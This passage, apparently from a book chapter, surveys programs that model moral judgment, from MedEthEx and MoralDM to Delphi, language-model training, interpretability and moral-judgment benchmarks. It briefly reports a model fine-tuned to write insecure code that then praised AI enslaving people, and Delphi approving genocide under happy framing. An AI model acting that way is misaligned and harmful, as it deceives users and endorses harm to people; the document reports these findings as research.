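| False rumours; a drug that only eases the symptoms of a passing virus | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |
| Depression; safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth | −2 | 0 | +4 | Try again |

MedEthEx learned its principle from a few cases like these, using inductive logic programming. It began with a rule so general that it ranked every action above its alternative. It then added minimum differences in the scores until the rule gave no wrong answers on the examples. Where one set of minimums could not cover all the right answers, it added separate clauses.

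Under the principle it found, a health care worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. In terms of the scores in the table, the worker should challenge the decision if the autonomy difference is no worse than −2 and either the harm difference is at least 1 or the benefit difference is at least 3. The religious patient's case does not meet the autonomy condition, while the case of the patient with the virus meets it but does not meet the harm or benefit condition.

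### Eighteen cases

Sources disagree on how many cases MedEthEx could distinguish. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach 2007) gives 16. The program's builders counted 18, which is the number of combinations of two levels of autonomy, three levels of possible harm and three of possible benefit. The program learned a principle from four of these cases, and its builders reported that the principle gave the answers ethicists agreed on for the other 14.

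An ethicist could have written out all eighteen answers in an afternoon, so the program was useful mainly for the principle it produced, which is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute. A neural network trained on the same verdicts might have matched them without producing a principle that anyone could read. The Andersons thought that ethicists had not stated this principle before, though ethicists had agreed on the cases behind it.

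As with Moral Reasoner, though, the input already contains much of the judgment. Someone has to decide whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the religious patient and the frightened one differ by one point on that scale. A doctor might think a belief that forbids all medicine is irrational, and the patient's relative might find that insulting. MedEthEx would produce a different answer for each of them and could not help them settle the disagreement.

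Subtracting the scores also loses information. A treatment may turn a slight loss into a slight benefit, from −1 to +1, or turn no benefit into a great one, from 0 to +2. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the principle has to treat them alike.

More recently, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* evaluated language models on cases about patient autonomy. Doctors don't have to give such a model scores, but they also have none to dispute if they disagree with its answer.

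### From MedEthEx to GenEth

The Andersons' later program GenEth, from 2014, infers duties from cases instead of starting with a fixed list. An ethicist describes each case by naming the possible actions, the ethically relevant features and how far each action involves them, then says which action is right. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature and learns a principle in the same form as before.

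GenEth also uses contradictions to detect missing information. If an ethicist had described the religious patient and the frightened patient only in terms of harm and benefit, the two cases would have had identical scores but opposite answers, so no principle based on those scores could get both right. GenEth would report the contradiction, and the ethicist could then add autonomy as a third feature or use a finer scale.

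This is a clever way to build up a list of duties, similar to how HYPO's designers might have discovered a new dimension in a legal dispute. But the program cannot distinguish a contradiction caused by a missing feature from one that arises because an ethicist made a mistake or two ethicists disagree. Someone who always responded to a contradiction by adding a feature could make any set of answers consistent, including bad ones.

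The Andersons tested the principles GenEth had learned in four areas, including medical treatment and assisted driving, by putting 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The ethicists chose the same answer as the program about 88 per cent of the time. One of the five worked on the project, and the Andersons deliberately used areas where they expected agreement, so the result is weak evidence of how often ethicists would agree with the program on more disputed questions.

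### Values that people refuse to trade

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a convoy of food trucks heading for a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) reports that 63 per cent of the participants refused to divert the convoy.

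Some psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, also called protected values, which people refuse to trade for others. Someone who holds human life sacred pays more attention to whether an action would cause a death than to how many people it would save. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presented MoralDM, a model meant to reproduce these judgments.

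1. A person rewrites the story in simplified English, and a language program translates it into logical statements, with the person choosing between possible readings. Using general-purpose software for this makes it harder for the researchers to describe a case in whatever way produces the right answer.
2. Rules check whether the case involves a sacred value. Here it does, because the order to the convoy would cause deaths.
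3. The program adds up the consequences. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a total of 900. Leaving it alone has a total of −900.
4. It decides whether the totals are close or far apart. Sacred values make it less sensitive to numbers, so it treats these totals as close.
5. It chooses an action. If no sacred value is involved, it picks the higher total. If one is involved and the totals are close, it picks the action that does not violate the value. If the totals are far apart, it picks the higher total after all.

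The program therefore leaves the convoy alone. The last rule allows for people who would give up a sacred value when enough is at stake.

The fourth step depends on a number *k* between 0 and 1. Two totals count as close if the difference between them is no more than *k* times the larger one, ignoring minus signs when finding the larger. Totals of 1,000 and 900 differ by 100, so they are close if *k* is 0.2, which allows a difference of up to 200, but not if *k* is 0.05, which allows only 50. The program raises *k* when a sacred value is involved and lowers it when there is none.

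The printed formulas do not produce the result for the convoy. *k* starts at 1 minus the ratio of the two totals' sizes, which is 0 here because both sizes are 900. The formula for the increase, *k*/(1 − *k*), also gives 0, but Dehghani and colleagues use an increase of 1. Even if *k* is 1, 900 and −900 differ by 1,800, which is more than 900, so the totals should count as far apart and the program should divert the convoy. The working program presumably used a slightly different calculation. The paper also cites a finding that people become more sensitive to numbers when they act on the source of a harm, but it describes the program as becoming less sensitive in that situation.

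### Reasoning from earlier dilemmas

Alongside these rules, MoralDM compares each new dilemma with every one it has already solved. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that matches the relations in two descriptions, much as SIROCCO did with its engineering cases. In one stored dilemma, a road safety programme saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving the money elsewhere could save 200 lives, but the 50 would be lost. MoralDM's decision was not to move the money, and it matches that decision to leaving the convoy alone.

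The program counted an old case only if it was similar enough to the new case and had the same relation between its totals. It then picked the action that the most old cases supported. If the rules and the old cases disagreed, the 2008 version followed the rules. In his dissertation a year later, Dehghani changed this so that a very similar old case could override the rules.

The rules and the cases make up for each other's gaps. The program had no rule that made Israeli land a sacred value for Israelis, so the rules failed on a dilemma about settlements. The program then compared the dilemma with cases such as one about a nature reserve, and still reached the answer that most people gave.

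### MoralDM's tests

Dehghani and colleagues first ran the program on eight dilemmas from two psychology studies. It gave the participants' usual answer to all eight. When it used only the cases, it gave that answer to five, partly because it had nothing in memory when it started. The second test used all twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's study.

| | Eight dilemmas | Twelve dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
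| Rules and cases together | 8 | 11 |
| Rules alone | 8 | 8 |
| Cases alone | 5 | 11 |

The perfect score in the first test is less impressive than it looks, because Dehghani and colleagues chose dilemmas in which people had preferred the action with the lower total. A program that always picked the lower total would also have scored eight out of eight. They also needed dilemmas in which people prefer the higher total, to show that MoralDM can tell the two kinds apart. In the second test, the language program could not translate eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand, which brought back the risk that the program was supposed to reduce.

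A third test measured how much the stored cases helped. The researchers formed all 254 possible libraries of one to seven of the eight solved dilemmas, and used each library to solve the dilemmas it did not contain. Larger libraries gave more right answers and fewer failures to answer, but there is no sign that they reduced mistakes. The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant.

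The libraries also contained only correct decisions, because the researchers added a decision to memory only if it matched what people had said. JUDGE had no such check. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus found that comparing a new dilemma with every case in MoralDM's memory becomes unworkable as the number of cases grows. They explored having the program merge similar cases into generalizations.

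All these scores measure agreement with what most participants said. For the convoy, 37 per cent of people gave the other answer, and MoralDM could not represent them unless someone changed its settings. Matching the majority is a reasonable goal for a psychological model, but Dehghani also wrote that robots in medicine and the military should be able to make morally correct judgments. A program that leaves 1,000 people to die because most participants would have done so has not shown that it can make such judgments.

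### What MoralDM was first at

Dehghani's dissertation calls MoralDM "the first computational model of recognition-based moral decision making". The claim covers only recognition-based decisions, in which a person sees that a situation is like an earlier one, or that a known rule or role applies to it, and acts accordingly. The psychologist Elke Weber distinguished these from decisions made by calculating costs and benefits and from those made by following one's feelings.

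Even so, JUDGE has a good claim to have come first, because it assessed crimes by retrieving similar ones more than twenty years earlier. Bain was modelling how judges set sentences, whereas MoralDM chooses what to do in a dilemma, and he did not test his program against experiments. One could argue that these differences weaken JUDGE's claim, but the dissertation's wording does not draw them.

The 2008 paper does not discuss JUDGE or cite Bain, Carbonell, Reeves or Shultz. It does cite the earlier ethics programs MedEthEx, TRUTH-TELLER and SIROCCO, and describes all three as advisers to people. It credits part of MoralDM's design to Patrick Winston, whose 1982 work combined precedents with rules. It also compares MoralDM with CARA, a system that used opinions from blogs to model how cultural groups make decisions.

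### John's friend and the bank

Each procedure depends heavily on its users' choices, as the case of John robbing a bank for his friend's operation shows. A user of Thagard's network would enter claims such as "John should rob the bank", "John's friend should get the operation" and "nobody should threaten the bank's employees", then choose a weight for every link. Nothing limits which claims the user can include, so an opponent of the robbery could add that the depositors need their savings, that the police may shoot someone and that John is setting a bad example. Each addition would make the network less likely to accept the robbery, even if all three together mattered less than the friend's life.

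GenEth would need fewer numbers from John's advisers, because it would learn the thresholds from agreed cases. Ethicists would probably agree that a man may break his neighbour's window to escape from a fire, and that John may not rob a bank to buy a car. John's new case falls in the wide gap between these two. If it met none of the learned thresholds, the principle would favour neither action. Asking ethicists about more cases in the gap could help, but they are most likely to disagree about those cases.

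MoralDM could produce an answer without new examples, provided that its sacred values include life. The robbery threatens the employees' lives, and the two sides do not differ vastly in the number of people at risk, so the program would rank John's doing nothing above the robbery. It would also allow the man to break the window, since doing so kills nobody.

But suppose John can take the money from a stranger's account by computer, without threatening anyone. The theft would no longer violate the value of life, and it would save his friend, so MoralDM would approve it. A programmer could prevent this by adding property to the sacred values. The program might then reject taking a stranger's boat to rescue a drowning child, unless someone also gave it a rule for choosing between two sacred values.

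## Learning moral judgment from examples

A person had to describe each case for GenEth and MoralDM in terms the programs could weigh, and a person had to set the links in Thagard's network. While researchers were writing the early programs, some philosophers in cognitive science doubted that moral knowledge takes this form. They were drawn to connectionism, which explains thinking by neural networks. In these networks, many simple units pass signals to one another, and learning changes the strength of the connections. The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland argued that people learn right and wrong much as they learn to recognise faces, from many examples.

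### Moral skill without rules

Churchland developed this view in books published in 1989 and 1995. *Rules*, a later restatement, begins with creatures that have no language. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile for stealing an infant's food and give the food back, though it has no words to state a rule against theft. Churchland also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly.

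His other main argument comes from skills. A coach can tell a novice basketball player to pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring, but the novice won't learn from this how to spot that teammate. Memorising ten thousand more rules would not help, because the player could never find the right one in time.

Computers can play chess by following rules. But with about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead two moves by each side means checking 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking ahead four moves by each side means checking about 656 billion. Churchland estimates that the brain runs at most about a hundred cycles a second, so human players must be doing something other than checking every sequence.

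He proposes instead that the brain represents a situation as a pattern of activity across many neurons, as a television represents a face by the brightness of its pixels. Experience groups similar patterns together. On this view, people who see two men tie dynamite to a rabbit recognise cruelty straight away, without comparing the rabbit's health with the men's entertainment, as THUNDER did.

These arguments work well against the idea that people consult a list of rules. Churchland tells of a congressman who defended displaying the Ten Commandments as the foundation of morality, but could name only three of them on television. Yet people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, so he may have been following rules he couldn't recite. Aunt Betty had spent decades talking about right and wrong before her stroke, and that talk may have shaped the skill she kept. The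 chess argument applies to searching through billions of possibilities, but Moral Reasoner needed only a few rules to reach a verdict.

### The need to give reasons

The British philosopher Andy Clark was sympathetic to connectionism, but in *Word and Action* (2000) he argued that neither know-how nor rules alone can account for moral thought, and that much depends on how people use language alongside more basic abilities. Guarini, in *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996), had already looked for a middle position, in which moral knowledge is general but not made up of exceptionless rules.

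Suppose two parents disagree about whether their son's joke about a classmate was cruel, and each is relying only on an immediate impression. To get further, one of them has to point something out, such as the fact that the classmate's father has just lost his job. A recogniser that can only output "cruel" provides no such reason for anyone to examine or dispute.

Churchland accepted Clark's point. His reply, reprinted as *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2009), calls Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat". It describes moral thought as an interaction between the brain's nonverbal mechanisms and the social world's "scaffolding", much of which is language.

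### Jack and Jill

Moral philosophers also asked whether a network could learn moral verdicts without principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles and particularists deny this. When critics asked the particularist Jonathan Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that neural networks might show how.

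The philosopher Marcello Guarini, at the University of Windsor, built a network to explore this suggestion. Wallach says Guarini trained it on 22 short cases of killing or allowing to die, then gave it 38 others. In the training cases, it counts as permissible for Jack to kill Jill when he saves innocent lives, but not when he makes a lot of money. Wallach reports that the network was "relatively good" at classifying the new cases but gives no percentage.

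The network could also pick up a bias towards men or women if its training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing the same things equally often. A programmer writing rules would never think to include the killer's sex, but a network can learn to rely on it unless the examples show that it is irrelevant.

Guarini describes a later version of the network with eight input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. Each phrase, such as "Jill", "kills" or "in self-defence", is represented as a list of eight numbers, and the network receives one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the values of its hidden units to 24 context units, which feed them back when the next phrase arrives, so the network builds up a representation of the whole case. The target output is 1 for a permissible case and −1 for an impermissible one.

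| Case | Target |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved | 1 |

The vocabulary was tiny, with two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. If a case has at most one motive and at most one consequence, there are 2 × 2 × 7 × 9, or 252, possible cases. Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267, some of them with several motives or consequences. As in the earlier programs, phrases in the input such as "to defend the innocent" already contained part of the judgment.

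Guarini compared two ways of training. In the first, the network received a verdict only at the end of a case. In the second, it also received verdicts on the shorter cases inside the longer one, for instance after "in self-defence" and again after "to defend the innocent". The second way was always faster, and some networks could not learn at all without it. This result somewhat weakens the support for Dancy, because the network can learn from the verdicts on shorter cases how each phrase changes the answer, which is close to the information a principle would contain.

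Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that neural networks might classify cases without principles but that reclassifying them was harder. People often change their minds by comparing two cases that they judged differently, and they revise one of the verdicts if they find no relevant difference. The network could not make this comparison or give reasons for its answers. Guarini thought that reclassification required principles, and that anyone who builds a machine that cannot re-examine its original examples assumes those examples contain no mistakes.

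A later paper, *Artificial Moral Cognition*, credits Guarini, among others, with suggesting that machines should learn moral behaviour from patterns in data. Its model combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, which keeps the more successful candidates and varies them.

### A case on the wrong side

Guarini also looked inside the trained network, using an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thought that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills. In line with this reply, Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and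 killing for the same reason as impermissible.

The values of the 24 hidden units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, measured how close these points were to the permissible and impermissible groups. He used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread. Suppose one group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. A point at 4 is nearer to the first average, but it is four of the first group's standard deviations from that average and only 1.2 of the second group's from the second average, so by this measure it is closer to the second group.

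In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to, but placed the case closer to the permissible group. Many permissible training cases had involved the same kinds of burden, and these features still affected where the network placed the case, though the connections to the output unit gave more weight to the killing.

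Guarini suggested that something similar might happen in people who oppose abortion after rape but find the violinist argument surprisingly forceful. They may already represent the two cases as similar without knowing it. He interpreted the features as contributory standards, which count for or against an action without settling the verdict. These standards resemble Ross's prima facie duties, although nobody had listed them for the network. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also raises doubts about whether such networks support Dancy's position.

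The result shows how two cases can be similar and still get different verdicts. It is not evidence about abortion, and Guarini did not claim it was. He chose the training cases, and a different selection could have put Jill's case somewhere else.

### Delphi

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried learning from examples on a far larger scale with a system called Delphi. It accepted almost any short description in English, and nobody had to break the description down into features by hand. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that "helping a friend" is generally good but "helping a friend spread fake news" is not.

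Delphi started as a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The researchers then trained it on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, assembled from five existing datasets. Many of the situations came from online forums and advice columns, and the judgments came mostly from paid crowd workers in the United States.

According to Nautilus, human raters accepted 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger general language model. The researchers concluded that size alone does not give a language model human values. The comparison favoured Delphi, though, because the test questions came from the same collection as Delphi's training examples, while GPT-3 had received no special training for the task.

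Delphi could judge situations that it had probably never encountered, such as beating up an ocelot for toys, which it judged wrong. But it judged that becoming a robot is bad and becoming a cyborg is acceptable. It also made much worse mistakes, such as approving of genocide when users added that this would make everybody happy. THUNDER could hardly have made that mistake, since it ranked health above enjoyment. Delphi had learned that phrases about happiness usually make an action sound better, and nothing in its training limited how much they could excuse.

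Changes in wording also cause errors in similar models. One model trained on Moral Stories, a dataset that Delphi also used, classified its test stories with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, rewrote stories to test whether such classifiers would notice morally important changes. Changing as few as three to five words so that the correct verdict changed could lower accuracy to about 51 per cent, close to chance. The model had apparently learned how moral and immoral stories are usually worded, which helps only when new stories are worded similarly.

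### Whose judgments Delphi learned

The computer scientist Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued that the Delphi project was mistaken from the start. Delphi turned the opinions of a particular group of people into a single answer, and an answer such as "it's wrong" reads as a moral verdict whatever its source. If 60 per cent of the crowd workers approve of something and 40 per cent object, a user who sees "it's okay" learns nothing about the disagreement. Majorities can also be wrong, as they often have been about the rights of minorities.

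Delphi's builders replied that it was meant to describe people's judgments rather than tell anyone what to do, and added a warning that its answers came from a survey of US crowd workers and might be offensive. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction between descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right, and normative ethics, the study of what is right. But the Delphi paper's abstract also includes the phrase "teaching machines moral sense", so the critics had some reason to think that the builders were claiming more.

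The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 describes Delphi more cautiously, as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants, and reports its bias and limited awareness of other cultures. It also connects the method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal that moral principles could be found by starting from people's judgments about particular cases. The connection is only partial, because Rawls wanted to find principles that explained the judgments of competent people who had thought carefully, while Delphi predicts the judgments of whoever answered the survey and leaves the principles implicit.

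Predicting what people think can still be useful. Awad and colleagues suggest training a program on doctors' decisions about who gets a hospital bed in an emergency. The program might reveal that the doctors consider something not in the official guidelines. This could be a sound consideration that the guidelines missed, or a prejudice. Ethicists and doctors would have to decide which it was, with help from the public.

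### How language models come to judge

Current language models acquire moral judgment in several stages, and only some of the training is specifically about morality. A model first learns to continue text of every kind, including novels, court rulings and arguments between strangers. It can better continue a story about a man who robs his grandmother if it has learned that most people will disapprove of him. The text also includes the reasons people give, so the model learns from the scaffolding that Clark and Churchland had in mind. Unlike Guarini's network, it can state a reason for its verdict, though that reason may not be what produced the verdict.

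At this point the model has no settled viewpoint. It can continue a sermon or a racist pamphlet with equal fluency. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, then on ratings. People see pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts these preferences, usually with this formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

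If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The ratings reflect moral considerations, but also accuracy, politeness and length. Because a single score combines them all, a rater who likes a confident tone may unintentionally influence what the model learns about ethics.

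Written principles give developers more direct control. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and developers then train it on the improved versions. The model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, which replaces some of the human ratings. People can read the list and object to it, as they could with THUNDER's values.

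The document Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models relies more on explanation than on rules. It still ranks safety first, then ethics, then the company's more specific guidelines, then helpfulness. A higher priority should generally win, but the model is supposed to weigh them together, which THUNDER's fixed ranking could not do.

Such a document still differs greatly from THUNDER's list. THUNDER looked up the ranking whenever it judged a plan, so moving salvation above health had an immediate and predictable effect. A sentence in a training document affects a model only by helping, along with the rest of the training, to set billions of connection strengths. A developer who edits the sentence has to train the model again and test it to see what has changed. A user can put a new ranking in the prompt, but how closely the model follows it also depends on training.

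THUNDER kept its knowledge of explosions in a structure called M-Blow-Up, separate from its judgment that harming the rabbit was wrong. JUDGE stored each sentence with the crime it punished. A programmer who damaged one of Moral Reasoner's rules changed only the conclusions that depended on it. In a language model, the same connections contribute to knowledge of dynamite and to disapproval of cruelty, so training on one thing can affect another. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including praise for the idea of AI enslaving people.

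### Looking for values inside a model

Researchers can try to recover some of the lost structure by studying a model's internal activity. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) audits a small model from Meta. For each of 17 prompts, including well-known dilemmas and political questions, it reports the proportion of neurons classed as ethical and the rank of the first such neuron.

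| Prompt | Ethical neurons | Rank of the first ethical neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem, pulling a lever | 5.2% | 4 |
| Trolley problem, pushing a man off a footbridge | 5.2% | 3 |
| Heinz dilemma | 6.3% | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4.6% | 13 |
| Tax policy | 5.5% | 42 |
| America's role in the world | 4.6% | 2 |
| Average of all 17 | 5.1% | 16.6 |

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts or stops it, which kills one person instead. Most people would pull a lever to divert the trolley but would not push a man in front of it. The proportion of neurons classified as ethical is the same for both cases and slightly higher for tax policy. These proportions depend on how the neurons were classified. They are not evidence of a separate moral component that switches on for moral questions, and they can't be used to predict the verdict.

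A value may instead correspond to a direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many neurons. The single evaluative dimension that Wang reported is one example. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to traits such as malice. They measured a model's average activity when it was told to be malicious and when it was told to be helpful, then subtracted the second from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activity made its answers more malicious, even without the instruction. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activity and saw the behaviour change.

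Researchers can find and even alter something value-like inside a model, but malice is a very broad trait. None of these results recovers a statement as specific as "health matters more than self-esteem", which Reeves could have changed by editing one line.

### Translating text for an explicit reasoner

Some researchers would rather not have the network learn values. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) compare systems that learn from people's opinions with systems that apply principles written in logic, and propose combining them. Learning from opinions cannot by itself show what is right, because people's approval of something doesn't make it right. In their design, a principle determines which factual statement must be true for a plan to be ethical, and data are used to judge whether it is true.

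In Awad and colleagues' somewhat similar example of matching kidney donors with patients, an explicit procedure finds the largest possible number of transplants, and weights drawn from the public's judgments break ties between solutions. If these weights favour patients in good general health, they might disadvantage poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. Because the weights are written down, someone who discovers the problem can change them.

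Language models make such combinations more practical, because they can do much of the encoding that people once did by hand. For *Lynch v. Fisher*, a language model could read the court's opinion and fill in Moral Reasoner's features, such as the driver's negligence. Shultz's rules would then produce the verdict. A user who disagreed with the verdict could see whether the problem was a feature or a rule, and change it.

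A system called Logic-Explainer, which Xin Quan and colleagues presented in 2024, has a language model and a logical reasoner correct each other:

1. The language model reads a short description of an action and drafts an explanation of which moral rule it breaks.
2. The system translates the explanation into logical form.
3. A solver tries to prove the conclusion from the statements in the explanation, and discards any that it doesn't need.
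4. If the proof fails, the language model supplies missing statements and the solver tries again.

Quan and colleagues found that this produced better explanations than the language model did alone, even when they asked it to reason step by step. More of the explanations were logically valid and fewer contained irrelevant statements, though many were still invalid after several rounds. The solver can check only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so it would accept a proof that the rabbit deserved to die if the language model supplied premises that implied it.

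The 2025 paper on Delphi also reports a hybrid that adds explicit reasoning to the trained model's judgments. In ProEthica, a person reviews what the language model extracts. This review matters because the model's own moral judgment can affect a description that is supposed to be neutral. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. A language model trained on human writing may have the same tendency. If it records a harm as intended partly because the harm was bad, Moral Reasoner's rules will count the recorded intent as independent evidence of guilt.

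A developer could test for this bias by giving the language model pairs of stories that differ only in whether the outcome is good or bad, and checking whether it fills in the accused's state of mind differently. The developer would still need to compare the results with those of human coders, who may share the bias.

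## Testing whether a model judges well

Most tests of a program's moral judgment compare its answers with people's, as Shultz did with court decisions in 1990. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as experts' opinions or crowd workers' answers. The value of such a comparison depends on who supplied the standard and who described the cases.

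### Six kinds of test

| Test | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run on chosen stories | THUNDER and the rabbit | The theory is complete enough to run and reach a sensible answer | Whether it works on a story the programmer did not prepare for |
| Agreement with courts | Moral Reasoner | The rules can reproduce real decisions from the facts entered | Whether the courts were right, and whether people reason this way |
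| Grades from experts | TRUTH-TELLER | Knowledgeable readers find the reasoning acceptable | Whether the program could make a good decision |
| Retrieval scores | SIROCCO | The program finds the rulings and principles that experts cite | Whether the user can apply them, and whether the experts were right |
| Match with survey answers | MoralDM, Delphi | The program predicts what most respondents think | Whether they are right, and what the minority thinks |
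| A benchmark for language models | A fixed set of many cases with a scoring method | The model does well on a wide range of similar cases | Whether it met the cases in training, and how it behaves elsewhere |

Grades also depend on what the graders compare a program with. TRUTH-TELLER's graders compared it with two texts by people with relevant training. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had people rate moral evaluations by a language model and by humans. The raters gave the model's evaluations higher ratings for quality, although they could still tell which were which. Aharoni and colleagues suggested a harder test using passages by people trained in ethics. A language model's explanation might be rated above an ordinary person's quick one but below an ethicist's.

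A program can match survey answers from one population and not another. Delphi, for example, learned mainly American opinion. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) evaluates 20 language models on 23 moral topics across 64 countries. A test like this can show in which countries a model predicts opinion well or badly, which a single average would hide.

### When most defendants are guilty

A high rate of agreement may only mean that one answer is very common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts convicted 80 of 100 defendants. A program that always prints "guilty" agrees with the courts 80 times and scores .80 without using any facts about the cases. Now suppose that two other programs each score .84:

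| Program | Convicted defendants it finds guilty | Acquitted defendants it clears | Agreement | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "guilty" | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | .80 | .50 |
| Program A | 80 of 80 | 4 of 20 | .84 | .60 |
| Program B | 66 of 80 | 18 of 20 | .84 | .86 |

Program A hardly differs from a program that always prints "guilty". Program B can distinguish convicted from acquitted defendants, but its overall agreement is no higher than A's. The last column averages the success rates for the two groups, so a constant answer can never score more than .50. Moral Reasoner's overall agreement of .84 on the legal cases could come from a program like A or one like B.

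The same problem can affect tests of language models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had five verdicts to choose from, and 55.6 per cent of the time they chose the one that blames only the other person. A program that always gave that verdict would match theirs more than half the time.

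### Who describes the case

In the early programs, the person who entered a case often settled its hardest question. Moral Reasoner cleared the accused in *Lynch v. Fisher* because of a single entry, in which Shultz recorded the pistol shot as an unforeseeable contribution.

Another coder might think that the shot was part of the harm the accused had started, since the collision had made the injured man delirious. This coder would enter no separate contribution and leave everything else unchanged:

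| | Shultz's entries | Another coder's entries |
|---|---|---|
| The accused caused the harm | Yes | Yes |
| The harm was an accident | No | No |
| The action was voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| The harm was foreseeable | Yes | Yes |
| There was an intervening cause | Yes | No |
| Result | Not responsible | Responsible |

The second result leads to blame because there was no justification for the collision. Both coders used the same rules and could have read the same court opinion, but they disagree about whether a careless driver is responsible for what an injured man does in delirium, which is the main moral question in the case. A researcher could measure this effect by having two people encode every case separately and reporting how many verdicts differ.

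Even when a language model reads a case as ordinary text, someone still has to write that text, and they may highlight the morally relevant facts in doing so. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging". They found it in almost all the evaluations they surveyed, and only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to extract the relevant facts.

A test question might be whether an engineer should report a brake part that failed a safety check. The wording makes it clear that the failure matters. For an AI system that manages the engineer's email, the failed check might appear in one line of a long message about delivery dates, with no one asking a moral question. A model could answer the test question correctly and still overlook that line.

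*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed testing five abilities separately: identifying the relevant features, judging their importance, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. Only three of the 69 evaluations in the survey tested whether a model recognises missing information. This ability matters in ordinary advice, because someone who hears that a patient has refused an antibiotic should ask why before recommending anything.

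*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) focuses on identifying relevant features. It generates 1,000 short cases covering many social settings and moral concerns, then alters them to see how this changes the features that eight models pick out. The alterations affected how many features the models listed, but the paper's overall assessment is optimistic.

### Learning the test

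A program can also do well on a test because someone has fitted it to the test cases. Shultz's repairs to his rules and the knowledge Reeves gave THUNDER may have worked only for the cases they were using.

The usual remedy is to hold back some cases until the program is finished, as Wogulis did when he tested his repaired rules. This is harder with a language model, because its developer may not know everything in its training text. Of the 69 evaluations in the survey, 66 used fixed datasets. Many of these are freely available online, so their questions and answers may be in a model's training text.

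Researchers can keep part of a dataset private or write new cases for each test. But private cases often come from the same sources as the public ones, so a model might learn the style of the test without seeing the private cases. Fitzgerald's edits to Moral Stories exposed this problem in a classifier. A good test therefore needs some cases that differ from the public ones both in how they were written and in what happens.

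### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose an American court in 1850 orders a man who escaped slavery to return to the person who claims to own him. One program agrees with the court, and another concludes that he should go free. If the test uses the court's decision as the correct answer, the second program's answer counts as a mistake. A test like this can't show that a program judges better than the people who supplied the answers, because every improvement on their judgment lowers the program's score.

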